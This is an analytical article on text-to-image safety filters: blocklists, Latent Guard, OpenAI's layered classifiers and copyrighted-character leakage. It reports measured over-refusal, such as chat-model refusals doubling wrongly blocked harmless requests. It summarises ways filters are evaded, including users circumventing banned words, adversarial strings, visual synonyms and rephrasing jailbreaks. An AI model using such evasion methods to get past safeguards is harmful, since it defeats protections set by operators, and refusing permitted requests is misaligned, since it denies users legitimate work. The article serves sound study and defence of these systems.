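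A ban on the substring "Xi" would have blocked prompts containing "taxi", "exit" or "Mexico", so a developer who wants to ban a short name practically has to use a longer phrase. The longer phrase blocks fewer innocent prompts but is easier to avoid, and PetaPixel reported that some users got around the ban.

Holz defended the ban by saying that political satire is "pretty not-okay" in China and could endanger people who use the service there. Some users objected that Midjourney was protecting an authoritarian leader while allowing fake pictures of Biden and Donald Trump. Holz's concern may have been genuine, but the filter could not distinguish satire from a respectful portrait. It also applied to users everywhere, including in countries where satire of Xi is legal.

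In *This Prompt Contains Prohibited Words*, Zweig (2025) describes asking the generator NightCafe for the "Massacre of the Innocents", a biblical scene that many medieval and early modern artists painted. NightCafe refused because the prompt contained "prohibited words". DALL·E 2 refused the poet Prudentius's description, from around the year 400, of the three wise men visiting the infant Jesus. Zweig changed the words one at a time and concluded that "virgin", "breast" and "womb" had caused the refusal.

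DALL·E 2 also drew "the crucifixion" when Zweig gave only the title, but refused a plain description of the same scene that mentioned the nails and the wound. A word list would produce this inconsistency, since the title contains no violent word, but a trained classifier could too, so the refusals do not show which kind of filter OpenAI used.

*Generic visuality of war* (2025) compared how Midjourney and the Russian generator Kandinsky depict Russia's war against Ukraine. Kandinsky refused prompts containing the word "Ukraine" and 49% of the study's war-related prompts, including every prompt about Russian attacks on Ukrainian cities. Midjourney produced pictures for all of them. The paper interprets Kandinsky's refusals as a sign of censorship. Midjourney's ban on "Afghan" had a different purpose, but blocking a word is equally easy for either purpose.

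### The case for blocklists

Bill Howe, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told The Intercept that companies "lock down the prompts" because it is the cheapest and quickest option. Howe criticised the practice for causing many false positives and false negatives, and said developers should correct the training data instead. But correcting the data is expensive and slow, as Howe acknowledged, and a company that receives a complaint about a particular picture has to do something in the meantime.

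A blocklist suits that situation because an operator can add a word within minutes, without collecting examples or retraining a model. Searching a short prompt for banned strings also takes almost no computation. The rule has no threshold to tune, so the same prompt always gets the same result until someone edits the list.

Users can also understand the decision. Midjourney told them which word was banned and warned that anyone who circumvented the filter to break the rules could lose access. A user with an innocent request knew which word to complain about, whereas Stable Diffusion's checker returned black images without explanation. Naming the word also helps people who want to evade the filter, but a company that runs its own service can suspend their accounts. PetaPixel reports that in early 2023 Midjourney sometimes temporarily blocked people for trying a banned word.

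Most importantly, a blocklist can prevent accidental copying. Someone who types the title of a famous photograph may want a new picture on the same theme and not realise that the model will return something close to the original. Banning the title blocks that request. The evasion Wen and colleagues demonstrated doesn't weaken this benefit, because someone who isn't trying to evade the filter has no reason to search for an alternative prompt. The benefit depends on how many accidental copies come from prompts containing the banned term, which neither paper measured.

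The choice of term matters as much as the decision to use a list. In an invented example, 50 out of a million prompts would copy McCurry's photograph. The word "Afghan" appears in 45 of them and in 955 harmless prompts. Banning the word stops 90% of the copies, but more than 95% of the prompts it blocks are harmless. Banning only the phrase "Afghan Girl" might stop 40 copies and block 20 harmless prompts. That lets through five more copies than banning the word, but blocks 935 fewer harmless prompts. For a company that mainly wants to prevent accidental copying, the phrase is the better choice.

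By the same reasoning, a blocklist is more suitable for an invented character with an unusual name, because few people type such a name for any other purpose. The film studios that sued Midjourney in 2025 argued that the company could have blocked their characters the way it already blocked other content.

Midjourney moved away from filtering prompts by words alone. Holz told The Intercept in 2023 that the company was testing "much smarter" algorithms that would not rely on banned words. In 2024, GZERO Media asked for a picture of Biden and Trump shaking hands, and Midjourney refused, saying its "AI moderator" had flagged the prompt as probably against its community standards. The request was innocuous, so the new system still produced false positives. Users could also no longer see from the message which word had caused the refusal.

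## Latent Guard and learned prompt classifiers

A filter that compares meanings instead of letters should catch paraphrases that a word list misses. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) built such a filter in *Latent Guard*. It keeps the main convenience of a blocklist, a list of forbidden concepts that an operator can edit, but compares each concept with the prompt as embeddings. The researchers wanted a filter that was harder to evade than Midjourney's word list and needed less computation than a large language model.

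Latent Guard takes its embeddings from the generator's own text encoder. A nonsense string can make the generator draw a forbidden subject only if the encoder maps it close to that subject's embeddings, so Latent Guard can catch strings that a word list would miss.

### Training data in matched pairs

Liu and colleagues began with 723 harmful concepts, such as "murder". They had a language model, Mixtral 8x7B, write short image prompts about each concept, then rewrite each prompt without the harmful part. For example, "a man gets murdered" might become "a man gets kissed". Because the two prompts share a subject, the filter has to learn which part of the first is harmful.

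The finished collection, CoPro, contains 226,104 prompts. The researchers trained the filter on 578 of the concepts and kept the other 145 for testing. They also made two harder versions of the unsafe test prompts. One replaced the concept word with a synonym. The other replaced it with an "adversarial" string, which a program chose so that the text encoder would represent it much like the original.

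### The layer on top of the text encoder

The text encoder itself stays unchanged. Liu and colleagues added a small layer with 1.3 million parameters, against the encoder's 63 million, and trained only that. The layer receives a concept and a prompt together and uses cross-attention, which weights each token of the prompt by its relevance to the concept:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

h = AV

The layer calculates Q from the concept's embeddings, and K and V from the prompt's. The vectors have length d = 128. Softmax turns the raw scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For the concept "murder" and the prompt "a man gets murdered", most of the weight should fall on "murdered". The layer makes 16 such comparisons in parallel and combines them into one embedding of the prompt.

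The same prompt therefore gets a different embedding for each concept on the list. Stable Diffusion's image checker uses a single embedding of the picture for all 17 of its concepts, which is why a busy background can hide an explicit detail. Latent Guard has a better chance of finding one forbidden element in a long description, because its attention weights can reduce the influence of the rest.

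### Contrastive training

Training pulls a concept's embedding towards that of the unsafe prompt written for it, and pushes it away from everything else in the batch: the harmless rewrite, the unsafe prompts for other concepts and their rewrites. If s is the similarity between the concept c and a prompt, u the matching unsafe prompt and n any of the others, the standard form of this loss is

loss = −log [ exp(s(c,u)/τ) / ( exp(s(c,u)/τ) + Σₙ exp(s(c,n)/τ) ) ]

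where τ is a constant that controls how heavily close rivals count. Suppose τ is 0.1, and "murder" has a similarity of 0.9 to "a man gets murdered", 0.8 to "a man gets kissed" and 0.1 to an unrelated prompt. The fraction is about 0.73 and the loss 0.31. If training lowers the similarity to the kissing prompt to 0.2, the loss falls to about 0.001. Nearly all of the improvement comes from separating the matched pair.

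The whole training run took about 30 minutes on one graphics card.

### The check at run time

Before the service opens, the operator calculates and stores an embedding h(c) for every concept on the list. When a prompt p arrives, the layer calculates its embedding h(p,c) for each concept in turn. The filter blocks the prompt if, for at least one c,

cos(h(c), h(p,c)) > t

where t is a threshold that the operator chooses. This is almost the same rule as in Stable Diffusion's checker, applied to the prompt instead of the picture.

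An operator can add a concept without retraining because the layer takes the concept as an input. The layer is trained to detect whether a concept and a prompt match, so the operator only has to run the new term through it and store the result. An ordinary classifier has a fixed set of answers, and adding one requires new examples and more training. Liu and colleagues give the example of a new US president, whose name an operator might want to block after an election.

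With 578 concepts, the check added about 1 millisecond per prompt and used 13 megabytes of memory. With up to 3,000 concepts, it took at most 35 milliseconds, while generating an image takes seconds. But the check takes longer as the list grows. If the time rose in proportion, a list of a million entries would take between 2 and 12 seconds per prompt, so a catalogue of every copyrighted photograph would need a faster search.

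### What Latent Guard caught

Liu and colleagues compared Latent Guard with four alternatives: a blocklist of the same concepts, two measures of similarity from existing models (CLIP and the language model BERT), and a 7-billion-parameter language model asked whether each prompt was unsafe. Half of the test prompts were safe, so guessing would score about 0.50. The table gives the proportion of prompts that each method classified correctly.

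| Method | Explicit: trained concepts | Explicit: new concepts | Synonym: trained concepts | Synonym: new concepts | Adversarial: trained concepts | Adversarial: new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 0.805 | 0.895 | 0.549 | 0.482 | 0.587 | 0.494 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.628 | 0.672 | 0.557 | 0.572 | 0.504 | 0.533 |
| BERT similarity | 0.632 | 0.739 | 0.549 | 0.594 | 0.509 | 0.512 |
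| Language model | 0.747 | 0.746 | 0.764 | 0.757 | 0.867 | 0.862 |
| Latent Guard | 0.868 | 0.867 | 0.828 | 0.824 | 0.829 | 0.819 |

Latent Guard did almost as well on the 145 new concepts as on the ones it was trained on, which supports the claim that operators can extend the list. The raw CLIP comparison did little better than guessing, so the encoder's embeddings are not enough without the added layer. The language model did better on adversarial prompts, but it took 0.383 seconds per prompt.

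The blocklist beat Latent Guard on explicit prompts for the new concepts, but the test favoured it because the researchers had told Mixtral to use the exact concept word in every unsafe prompt. If Mixtral always did so, the blocklist caught every unsafe prompt and its only errors were false positives. It would then have blocked about 21% of the safe prompts with 145 concepts on the list, and 39% with 578. Other benchmarks favour word lists in the same way. *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, for example, reports 92.9% accuracy for its keyword list on its own risky prompts.

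The researchers also measured AUC, the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one. On the trained concepts, Latent Guard had an AUC of 0.985 for explicit prompts, 0.914 for synonyms and 0.908 for adversarial strings. Removing cross-attention lowered the adversarial figure to 0.818, while removing the harmless rewrites from training lowered the synonym figure to 0.607, so the rewrites contributed more than cross-attention did.

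On two prompt sets outside CoPro, accuracy was lower, at 0.794 and 0.701, even though the researchers adjusted the threshold separately for each. When they cut the concept list to a tenth of its size, accuracy dropped to 0.548 and 0.561. Latent Guard recognises different wordings of a listed concept but offers little protection against unlisted ones.

Liu and colleagues proposed using Latent Guard alongside other safeguards. A word list that takes little compute would screen prompts first, and Latent Guard would check those that pass. The generator would then steer away from unsafe content, and an output filter would come last. They also warned that their published weights could help attackers write prompts aimed specifically at Latent Guard.

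### Later tests with a fixed false-positive rate

Latent Guard's accuracy of 0.868 means that it got about 13% of the prompts wrong, but that figure combines missed unsafe prompts with wrongly blocked harmless ones. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, separated the two by setting every filter's threshold to block 5% of harmless prompts, then counting the unsafe prompts it caught. They tested the filters on five generators, using eight sets of prompts about nudity or violence, several of them adversarial.

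Latent Guard caught only 40% to 43% on average, depending on the generator. GuardT2I, which uses a language model to turn the prompt's embeddings back into readable text and then checks that text, caught 40% to 42%. A conventional text classifier caught 25%.

These results are compatible with the high AUC figures, because AUC averages over every possible threshold, including ones that would block far too many harmless prompts for any real service. The retest also used different prompts, and *AEIOU* (2024) cautions that a defence that withstands one kind of adversarial prompt may fail against another. Still, the retest is closer to the choice an operator faces. If 1% of a million prompts broke the rules, a filter with a 40% catch rate and a 5% false-positive rate would block 4,000 forbidden prompts and 49,500 permitted ones.

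Li and colleagues were proposing a competing method, which gave them an interest in the result. Their method reads the generator's internal activity during the first 15 of 50 denoising steps and stops generation if that activity looks unsafe. At the same 5% false-positive rate, it caught 92% to 96%. It acts after generation has begun, so it is not an input filter, but the result suggests that the early stages of an image reveal a good deal that the prompt's text does not.

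Prompt filters remain easy to get around. Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* that plain rephrasing got restricted images past the safeguards of several systems, with success rates of up to 74.47%.

Stricter filters also refuse more harmless requests. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five image systems on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts that sounded risky. The systems that handled the harmful prompts more safely tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would mean identical rankings). The researchers had selected the harmless prompts because another model often refused them, so the refusal rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. But the correlation suggests that developers were mostly adjusting a threshold rather than building filters that could tell harmful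 prompts from harmless ones.

### Classifiers built on language models

In 2024, a language model was too slow for Liu and colleagues' purposes. But many newer generators already use one as their text encoder, so a classifier can reuse its embeddings with almost no extra computation.

In *InGuard*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba built a prompt classifier for five open-weight generators. They averaged the embeddings of a prompt's tokens and trained a network of at most 16 million parameters to grade the prompt for sexual content, gore and the presence of five protected characters: Snow White, Doraemon, the Minions, Elsa and SpongeBob SquarePants.

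It caught 95% to 99% of risky prompts and wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of harmless ones. Two conventional classifiers, which ran their own smaller language models, wrongly flagged 8% and 13%. The same process produced the training and test prompts, though from different source images, so the classifier would probably do worse on prompts from real users.

The classifier looks much worse by another measure from the same experiment. Wang and colleagues also generated a picture from every prompt with the safeguards off. Of the prompts that produced a safe picture, the classifier had flagged 35% to 47%. Many of these did ask for something forbidden, but the generator failed to draw it. Prompts that named Elsa, for instance, produced a recognisable Elsa only 22% to 67% of the time, depending on the generator. Flagging such prompts is an error if the rule concerns the picture, but not if it concerns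 the request. For copyright, the picture is usually what matters, and a classifier can't determine from the prompt alone what the picture will show.

Such mistakes matter less if a filter alters risky prompts instead of refusing them. InGuard blocks only the more severe sexual and gory prompts. For other risky prompts, including those that name a protected character, it alters the embeddings to remove the forbidden element, lets generation continue, and checks again about halfway through. Alteration alone made 30% to 68% of the unsafe pictures safe. The complete system was at least as safe as a conventional prompt classifier and image classifier used together, and it blocked or noticeably changed fewer harmless requests (2.6% to 4.5%, compared with 9.3% to 10.6%).

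*CGCE* (2025) describes a similar approach. Its classifier wrongly flagged 2,154 safe captions from COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs. A filter that refuses flagged prompts would have produced no images for these captions, but CGCE changed the embeddings so little that the images still matched.

### Listing a character or an artist

Latent Guard's design is not specific to nudity or violence, so an operator could add "SpongeBob" or "Steve McCurry" to its list as easily as "murder". But Liu and colleagues tested it only on harmful concepts, and Li and colleagues retested it only on nudity and violence, so neither study shows how it would perform on a character, an artist or a photograph.

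Latent Guard may not extend well to copyrighted characters, because all of its training pairs contrast something harmful with something harmless, and the 145 new concepts were harmful too. Liu and colleagues were surprised to find that safe and unsafe prompts had separated into two groups in the layer's embeddings, although the training objective did not require this. The layer may therefore have learned partly to recognise harm in general, which would help it detect a new term for violence but not a harmless character such as SpongeBob. An operator might have to retrain the layer on pairs such as "SpongeBob rides a bicycle" and "a boy rides a bicycle".

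The closest published test of the idea is in an appendix to *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024). The test used 200 descriptions of copyrighted characters and 200 ordinary prompts. One detector compared the embedding of each prompt with those of stored character descriptions and flagged the prompt if the cosine similarity exceeded 0.7. It caught 91.3% of the descriptions and wrongly flagged 4.4% of the ordinary prompts. A language model, asked whether each text resembled a copyrighted character, caught 93.7% and wrongly flagged 3.3%.

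Those are good results for text that may never mention a name, but the ordinary prompts were easy because the researchers chose ones that were unlikely to raise any copyright issue. The test therefore does not show whether the detectors would also block a new character who is yellow and lives in the sea. InGuard's benchmark included harder permitted cases, such as lookalikes and other characters from the same series, but its prompts named the protected characters. Its classifier also has a fixed label for each of the five, so adding a sixth would mean retraining. Descriptions are a serious gap in deployed systems. Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, found that 14 image models refused on average only 7% to 8% of prompts that described a character, celebrity or logo without naming it.

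A proper test for characters would combine the two benchmarks. It would measure how many descriptions the filter catches when the list contains only the character's name, and how many lookalikes it blocks by mistake. It should also include ordinary uses of the words in the name, such as "a snow white rabbit".

Artists' names are harder to filter because a name can refer to a whole style as well as to particular works. Even a filter that detected every reference to Steve McCurry would block a request for a new landscape in his manner, just as a word list would. It might also block prompts about other portrait photographers, whose names probably have similar embeddings, but none of these tests measured that.

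To block a memorised photograph, the operator would first have to decide what to put on the filter's blocklist. A title or caption describes the picture, but the prompts that reproduce it need not resemble either. To test the filter, the operator would run it on prompts known to produce copies and count how many it catches. The filter would also need a false-positive rate far below 5%, because so few prompts reproduce any one photograph.

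## OpenAI's layered filters from DALL·E 2 to today

A company can combine a word list, a prompt classifier and an output filter, so that if a forbidden request gets past one, the next may still block it. OpenAI has built up such a system since 2022. It describes the layers in system cards, which it publishes with new models to explain the risks it found and the safeguards it added. One card from 2026 includes enough detail to work out whether two of the layers tend to make the same mistakes.

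### DALL·E 2 and the filters on its input

OpenAI began previewing DALL·E 2 to a limited group in April 2022. It trained the model on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet, after removing violent and sexual ones. The service did not generate an image if its filters flagged the prompt or an uploaded picture. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) reports that the company improved the text filters as early users made their first 3 million images. During the preview, OpenAI also started rejecting uploads with realistic faces, as well as attempts to depict public figures.

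Filtering sexual content out of the training data biased the model against drawing women, because women appeared in a disproportionate share of the removed images, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). For DALL·E 3, the company relaxed its broad filters and added narrower ones for subjects such as graphic sexual content and hateful imagery.

### Five layers in DALL·E 3

DALL·E 3 ran inside ChatGPT, which gave OpenAI two more places to intervene. ChatGPT could refuse a request or rewrite it as a more detailed prompt for the generator.

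| Layer | What it works on | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data filter | Images, before training | The model learning forbidden subjects from explicit examples | Images it fails to recognise, and new combinations of permitted subjects |
| Refusal by ChatGPT | The conversation | Requests whose purpose is clear from the context | Requests that sound innocent |
| Prompt classifier and blocklist | Text | Forbidden meanings and listed names | Innocent descriptions and unlisted names |
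| Prompt rewriting | Text | Names of public figures and brands, which it replaces with general descriptions | Pictures of the same subject that the general description still produces |
| Output classifier | The finished image | Explicit pictures and public figures, whatever the prompt | Small details, and subjects outside its training |

Rewriting prompts also caused errors. An early version of the system sometimes drew a public figure even after ChatGPT had replaced the name with a general description. ChatGPT also added details about people to make the pictures more diverse, and once inserted a Filipino man and a white woman into a crowd of potatoes.

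OpenAI measured the combined effect of the layers on pictures of public figures. In a trial of the early version, about 3,500 images, or just under 2.6%, contained a public figure. The company then added refusals, a longer blocklist and an output classifier, and tested the result on 500 prompts written by GPT-4 to request public figures. The early version had produced public figures in 2.5% of the images, and the new one produced none. With 500 prompts and one image for each, a true rate of up to about 0.6% could still give the same result.

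A second test used 500 prompts from the trial that were likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them and the image component refused 29.0%. Public figures appeared in about 0.7% of cases, and the remaining 36.5% produced pictures without them. Neither test included harmless requests, so the results don't show how many of those the new measures blocked.

### Training the output classifier to find small details

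DALL·E 3's classifier for sexual images used CLIP's image encoder, as Stable Diffusion's checker did, and at first it had the same trouble with small explicit details. OpenAI trained a small model on top of the encoder instead of setting thresholds for a list of words. The table shows how successive changes affected the classifier. The last column covers 64 difficult explicit images, many with only a small offensive area.

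| Version of the classifier | Harmless images wrongly flagged | Explicit images caught, early-trial set | Explicit images caught, difficult set |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 22.3% | 73.5% | 1.6% |
| Better training settings | 16.9% | 83.0% | 10.9% |
| Corrected labels | 9.6% | 89.8% | 37.5% |
| More corrected data | 10.6% | 92.5% | 48.4% |
| Pasted details | 10.4% | 92.5% | 64.1% |
| Three crops per image | 10.4% | 93.9% | 78.1% |

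For the "pasted details" version, OpenAI took harmless pictures and covered a fifth of each with an explicit one. It also pasted harmless pictures into other harmless pictures so that the classifier wouldn't learn to flag any image with a patch in it. The final version checked three overlapping parts of each picture and used the highest score.

These changes raised the number of images caught in the difficult set from 1 of 64 to 50. They also show that a developer can reduce false negatives and false positives together by improving the training data. The three crops probably do cause some false positives that the table doesn't show. Taking the highest of three scores can only increase the number of flagged images, yet the false-positive rate stayed the same, possibly because the harmless test images were all square and the three crops were therefore identical.

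When the classifier flagged a picture, the system could send the prompt back to the generator and steer the new image away from whatever had triggered the flag, instead of refusing. With this method, prompts chosen to provoke suggestive pictures without asking for them produced such pictures only 0.7% of the time.

### When two filters make the same mistake

Suppose users send 1,000 forbidden requests, and each of two filters misses 10% of them. The first filter lets through 100. If the second filter's errors are independent of the first's, it misses 10% of those 100, so only 10 requests, or 1%, get through both. The general rule is

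P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The answer is 1% only if the last term is still 10%, which it often isn't.

Suppose instead that 900 of the requests use plain wording and 100 use misleading wording. Each filter misses 2% of the plain requests and 82% of the misleading ones, or 18 + 82 = 100 requests, so its overall miss rate is still 10%. Even if the filters' errors are independent within each group, about 900 × 0.02² ≈ 0.4 plain requests and 100 × 0.82² ≈ 67 misleading ones get past both. That is nearly 7% of all requests, almost seven times as many as in the first example. If the two filters missed the same requests, the second would block no others and 10% would get through.

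Text filters are likely to make the same mistakes because they rely on the same words. Testers of early versions of DALL·E 3 found that it was vulnerable to what OpenAI calls visual synonyms, harmless words for something that looks like a forbidden subject. If a prompt doesn't hint at the forbidden subject, a chat model, a prompt classifier and a blocklist may all miss it. OpenAI cited this weakness as a reason for using several kinds of safeguard.

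An output filter can examine the picture, where the forbidden subject is visible, but it can still inherit a text filter's mistakes through its training. OpenAI first labelled the training images for DALL·E 3's classifier by running their prompts through a text moderation tool. The company noticed that prompts flagged as unsafe sometimes produced safe pictures, which were then mislabelled. The method would also label an explicit picture safe if its prompt sounded innocent, which would train the classifier to repeat the text tool's mistakes. When OpenAI corrected the labels using a tool that examined the images, the share of images the classifier caught in the difficult set rose from 10.9% to 37.5%.

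### What refusals by the chat model added in 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI moved image generation into GPT-4o. The chat model could refuse before it called the image tool, and classifiers could then block the prompt or an uploaded picture. The output filter now included a "reasoning monitor", a model OpenAI had trained to apply its content rules to text and images. Unusually, OpenAI's system card reports how often the system refused harmless requests, with and without the chat model's refusals.

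| Test set | Unsafe results, filters only | Unsafe results, chat refusals added | Harmless requests refused, filters only | Harmless requests refused, chat refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations by human red-teamers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Synthetic conversations | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Prompts based on real use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

In the human red-teamers' conversations, the chat model stopped about a third of the unsafe results that the other filters had missed, but it more than doubled the refusals of harmless requests. The increase was largest for violent, abusive and hateful imagery, where the share of harmless requests refused rose from 8.3% to 20.5%. Many people would think the added safety doesn't justify refusing so many harmless requests from an illustrator or a history teacher.

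The chat model stopped only about 4% of the remaining unsafe results on prompts based on real use. It may have made the same mistakes as the other filters or refused very little. The card has no figures for the chat model on its own that would show which. It also doesn't explain why unsafe results were more common with these prompts than with those written to defeat the filters.

OpenAI used a separate classifier to filter uploaded photographs, because it did not allow users to edit realistic pictures of children at launch. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier recognised 97% of the photorealistic children. One in five of the images it labelled as photorealistic children showed something else, such as young-looking adults. OpenAI had set it to treat doubtful cases as children, which was reasonable because missing a child could do far more harm than wrongly refusing an edit.

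### The prompt check and the image check in 2026

OpenAI's April 2026 card on ChatGPT Images 2.0 compares individual layers with the combined system. OpenAI generated pictures from 3,112 prompts designed to break its rules, and a grading model judged which pictures were unsafe. OpenAI counted how many of the unsafe pictures each layer would have stopped on its own. It repeated the test in thinking mode, running the prompts more than once because that mode produced few unsafe pictures. The last row of the table is calculated from the other figures.

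| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Unsafe pictures | 685 | 464 |
| Prompt check alone stopped | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Image check alone stopped | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Both checks together stopped | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Both checks missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Expected misses if errors were independent | 20 (2.9%) | 56 (12.0%) |

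The number of unsafe pictures that got past both checks is close to what independent errors would produce. In standard mode, the image check missed 87 unsafe pictures, and adding the prompt check reduced that to 27. That is seven more than independent errors would produce, but chance could account for some of the excess. A text check and an image check therefore work well together, even though neither is especially accurate alone.

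OpenAI trained thinking mode to turn forbidden requests into safe ones. Before filtering, only 6.7% of its pictures were unsafe, compared with 22.0% in standard mode. If the filters had missed 3.9% of those unsafe pictures, as they did in standard mode, about 0.26% of all pictures would have been unsafe and got through. The actual figure was 0.84%, almost the same as the 0.87% in standard mode. Thinking mode probably removed many of the requests that the filters would have stopped anyway, which left the filters with the harder ones.

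The generator's own contribution to safety varies greatly by subject. In OpenAI's September test, the larger Images 2.5 model produced a safe picture for 90.4% of the political prompts but only 10.4% of the sexual ones. The filters blocked another 89.1% of the sexual prompts, and 0.52% led to an unsafe picture that got through. OpenAI also uses classifiers to reduce explicit material in its training data, but these results suggest it still depends heavily on the later filters.

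OpenAI chose the prompts behind these percentages, graded the pictures automatically and decided what to publish. Its figures for Images 2.0 show how much the results depend on the test. In the April test, 0.87% of pictures in standard mode were unsafe and got through, compared with 1.64% when OpenAI used Images 2.0 as the baseline in September. The larger 2.5 model's rate of 1.09% is lower than that baseline, but the difference is not statistically significant.

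The April card, like the September one, leaves out refusals of harmless requests, so readers cannot tell from either whether OpenAI has reduced the high refusal rates from 2025. Outsiders still cannot inspect the filters or reliably tell which layer refused a request. OpenAI then released Images 2.6 in November 2026 and lists a separate card for it on its *Deployment safety* page.

### Copyrighted characters and living artists

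DALL·E 3 had five layers of protection, but the copyright measures OpenAI reports acted only on text. The system refused some prompts and rewrote others, for example by describing branded objects in general terms. The card describes output classifiers for sexual images and public figures but none for copyrighted characters or photographs, so no layer was designed to catch them when an innocent prompt produced them. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not anticipate every variation and advised commercial users to check the pictures.

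The Decoder found some of the copyright rules in ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions given to the chat model. Such instructions can cover cases missing from a blocklist, but a language model may interpret them differently from one conversation to the next. The system prompt also had ChatGPT translate requests into English, which would help an English blocklist catch names and phrases in other languages if OpenAI applied the list after translation.

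With DALL·E 3, OpenAI added a rule for living artists. ChatGPT would refuse to imitate their styles, and the company would keep a blocklist of their names. The model's system card shows the effect of a name with two pictures of a cat, one from a prompt that mentions Picasso and one from the same prompt without his name. Both prompts ask for abstract features and bright colours, so the second still describes the style.

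The rule only loosely follows copyright law. It blocks imitations of a living artist's style even when they would be legal. It does not cover Picasso, who died in 1973, although many of his paintings are still under copyright.

In 2025, OpenAI kept the refusal to imitate living artists' styles for GPT-4o, calling it a conservative approach while it learned how artists used the system. The GPT-4o system card does not mention the blocklist. OpenAI also relaxed its rule on public figures. It had tried to stop DALL·E from drawing them at all, but it allowed GPT-4o to draw adult public figures unless they opted out. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, OpenAI's head of model behaviour described a wider move away from blanket refusals and towards preventing real-world harm.

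That protection covers living artists, but does not clearly cover studios. Soon after the launch, ChatGPT was producing pictures that looked as if it had "traced Studio Ghibli's homework", in the words of PC Gamer's *OpenAI's GPT-4o model gets image generation update*. Hayao Miyazaki, a co-founder of the Japanese animation studio, was alive at the time.

The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 mention neither artists' styles nor copyrighted characters. OpenAI may still enforce its earlier rules, but none of its cards for DALL·E 3, GPT-4o, Images 2.0 or Images 2.5 reports how often a request for a living artist's style or a copyrighted character gets through.

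## Copyrighted characters produced without being named

Most of the evidence on how often generators produce copyrighted characters comes from outside researchers. They have found that a filter on characters' names misses many cases, because generators often produce a famous character from a description that doesn't name it. The user may not have had the character in mind.

### Why a description is enough

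An image generator learns to associate words with images from captioned pictures. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 pictures of purple foxes playing trumpets in its training data show an invented cartoon character called Tootle. When someone asks for a purple fox with a trumpet, the model will probably draw Tootle. A blocklist containing "Tootle" would let the prompt through because the prompt doesn't include the name.

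Deduplication does not solve the problem either. The 950 pictures show the character in different poses and settings, so there are few repeated images to remove.

Zhang, Teoh and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Copyright Risks of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that ChatGPT refused a direct request for copyrighted material but drew the Superman logo in response to a generic prompt. Tom's Hardware reported in *Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader smoking pot* that ChatGPT refused to draw characters such as Mickey Mouse when asked for them by name, while Microsoft's Bing, using the same DALL·E 3 model, drew them.

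### How often unnamed characters appeared

The most detailed study of the problem is *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, by He, Huang and colleagues. They tested five image models and one video model on 50 popular characters, including superheroes, Disney princesses and video-game heroes, from 18 studios and subsidiaries. Most of their figures come from Playground v2.5, an open-weight image model.

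The researchers showed each picture to GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, and asked whether the picture contained a copyrighted character and, if so, which one. Six of the authors labelled 200 pictures, and GPT-4V agreed with their majority verdict on 82.5%. When the question named the character to look for, agreement fell to 69%. With this error rate, GPT-4V's labels can show large differences between defences, but not differences of one or two characters.

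Playground produced about 30 of the 50 characters when prompted with their names. With 60-word descriptions that left out the names, it produced 24 in the main test and an average of 21 in another set of runs, a reduction of only about 20% to 30%.

Shorter prompts also produced the characters. The researchers ranked words by how often they appeared with each character's name in LAION-2B, a large collection of captioned web images. Prompts containing only the top five words produced about 20 characters, and for some characters two general words were enough. Words chosen from these captions mostly worked better than words from plain text, which suggests that the model learned to associate the words with the characters from captioned images.

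Playground depended heavily on the exact spelling of names. When the researchers changed one letter in each name, it produced 8 of the 50 characters, and when they changed three, it produced 1. Newer generators that read prompts with a language model probably cope better with misspellings.

DALL·E 3 refused prompts that named the characters but drew some of them from descriptions. The paper gives examples of this but no rate.

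GPT-4 wrote the descriptions after the researchers asked it what each character looked like. Someone who wants a cartoon animal would usually write a vaguer prompt, so these figures do not show how often characters appear by accident. *InGuard* offers a rough comparison for newer models. When five generators produced images from its lookalike descriptions and other permitted prompts, a vision-language model flagged at most 3.2% of the images in any group. Newer generators can apparently produce something close to a famous character without reproducing the character itself.

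### Rewriting the prompt and steering away from the character

Luxi He and colleagues tested two defences that change a request instead of refusing it. One was prompt rewriting, done by GPT-4 with instructions based on those ChatGPT appeared to use for DALL·E 3.

The other defence is a negative prompt, a list of things that the picture should not contain. At each denoising step, the model makes one noise prediction for the prompt P₊ and another for the negative prompt P₋. The software combines them as follows:

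combined prediction = ω · ε(P₊) + (1 − ω) · ε(P₋)

Here ω controls the strength of the steering. If ω is 7.5, a common default, and the predictions at one point are 0.5 for the prompt and 0.3 for the negative prompt, the result is 7.5 × 0.5 − 6.5 × 0.3 = 1.8. The software exaggerates the difference between the two predictions, which pushes the picture away from what the negative prompt describes.

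The table shows the results for Playground when the user typed the character's name, averaged over three runs. Consistency measures whether the picture still shows the general subject, such as a cartoon mouse for Mickey Mouse. The researchers considered 0.75 high and 0.33 low.

| Defence | Characters produced, out of 50 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 0.75 |
| Negative prompt: "copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 0.74 |
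| Negative prompt: the character's name | 23.7 | 0.76 |
| Negative prompt: name and associated words | 20.7 | 0.72 |
| Rewriting | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| Rewriting, with the name as negative prompt | 7.7 | 0.81 |
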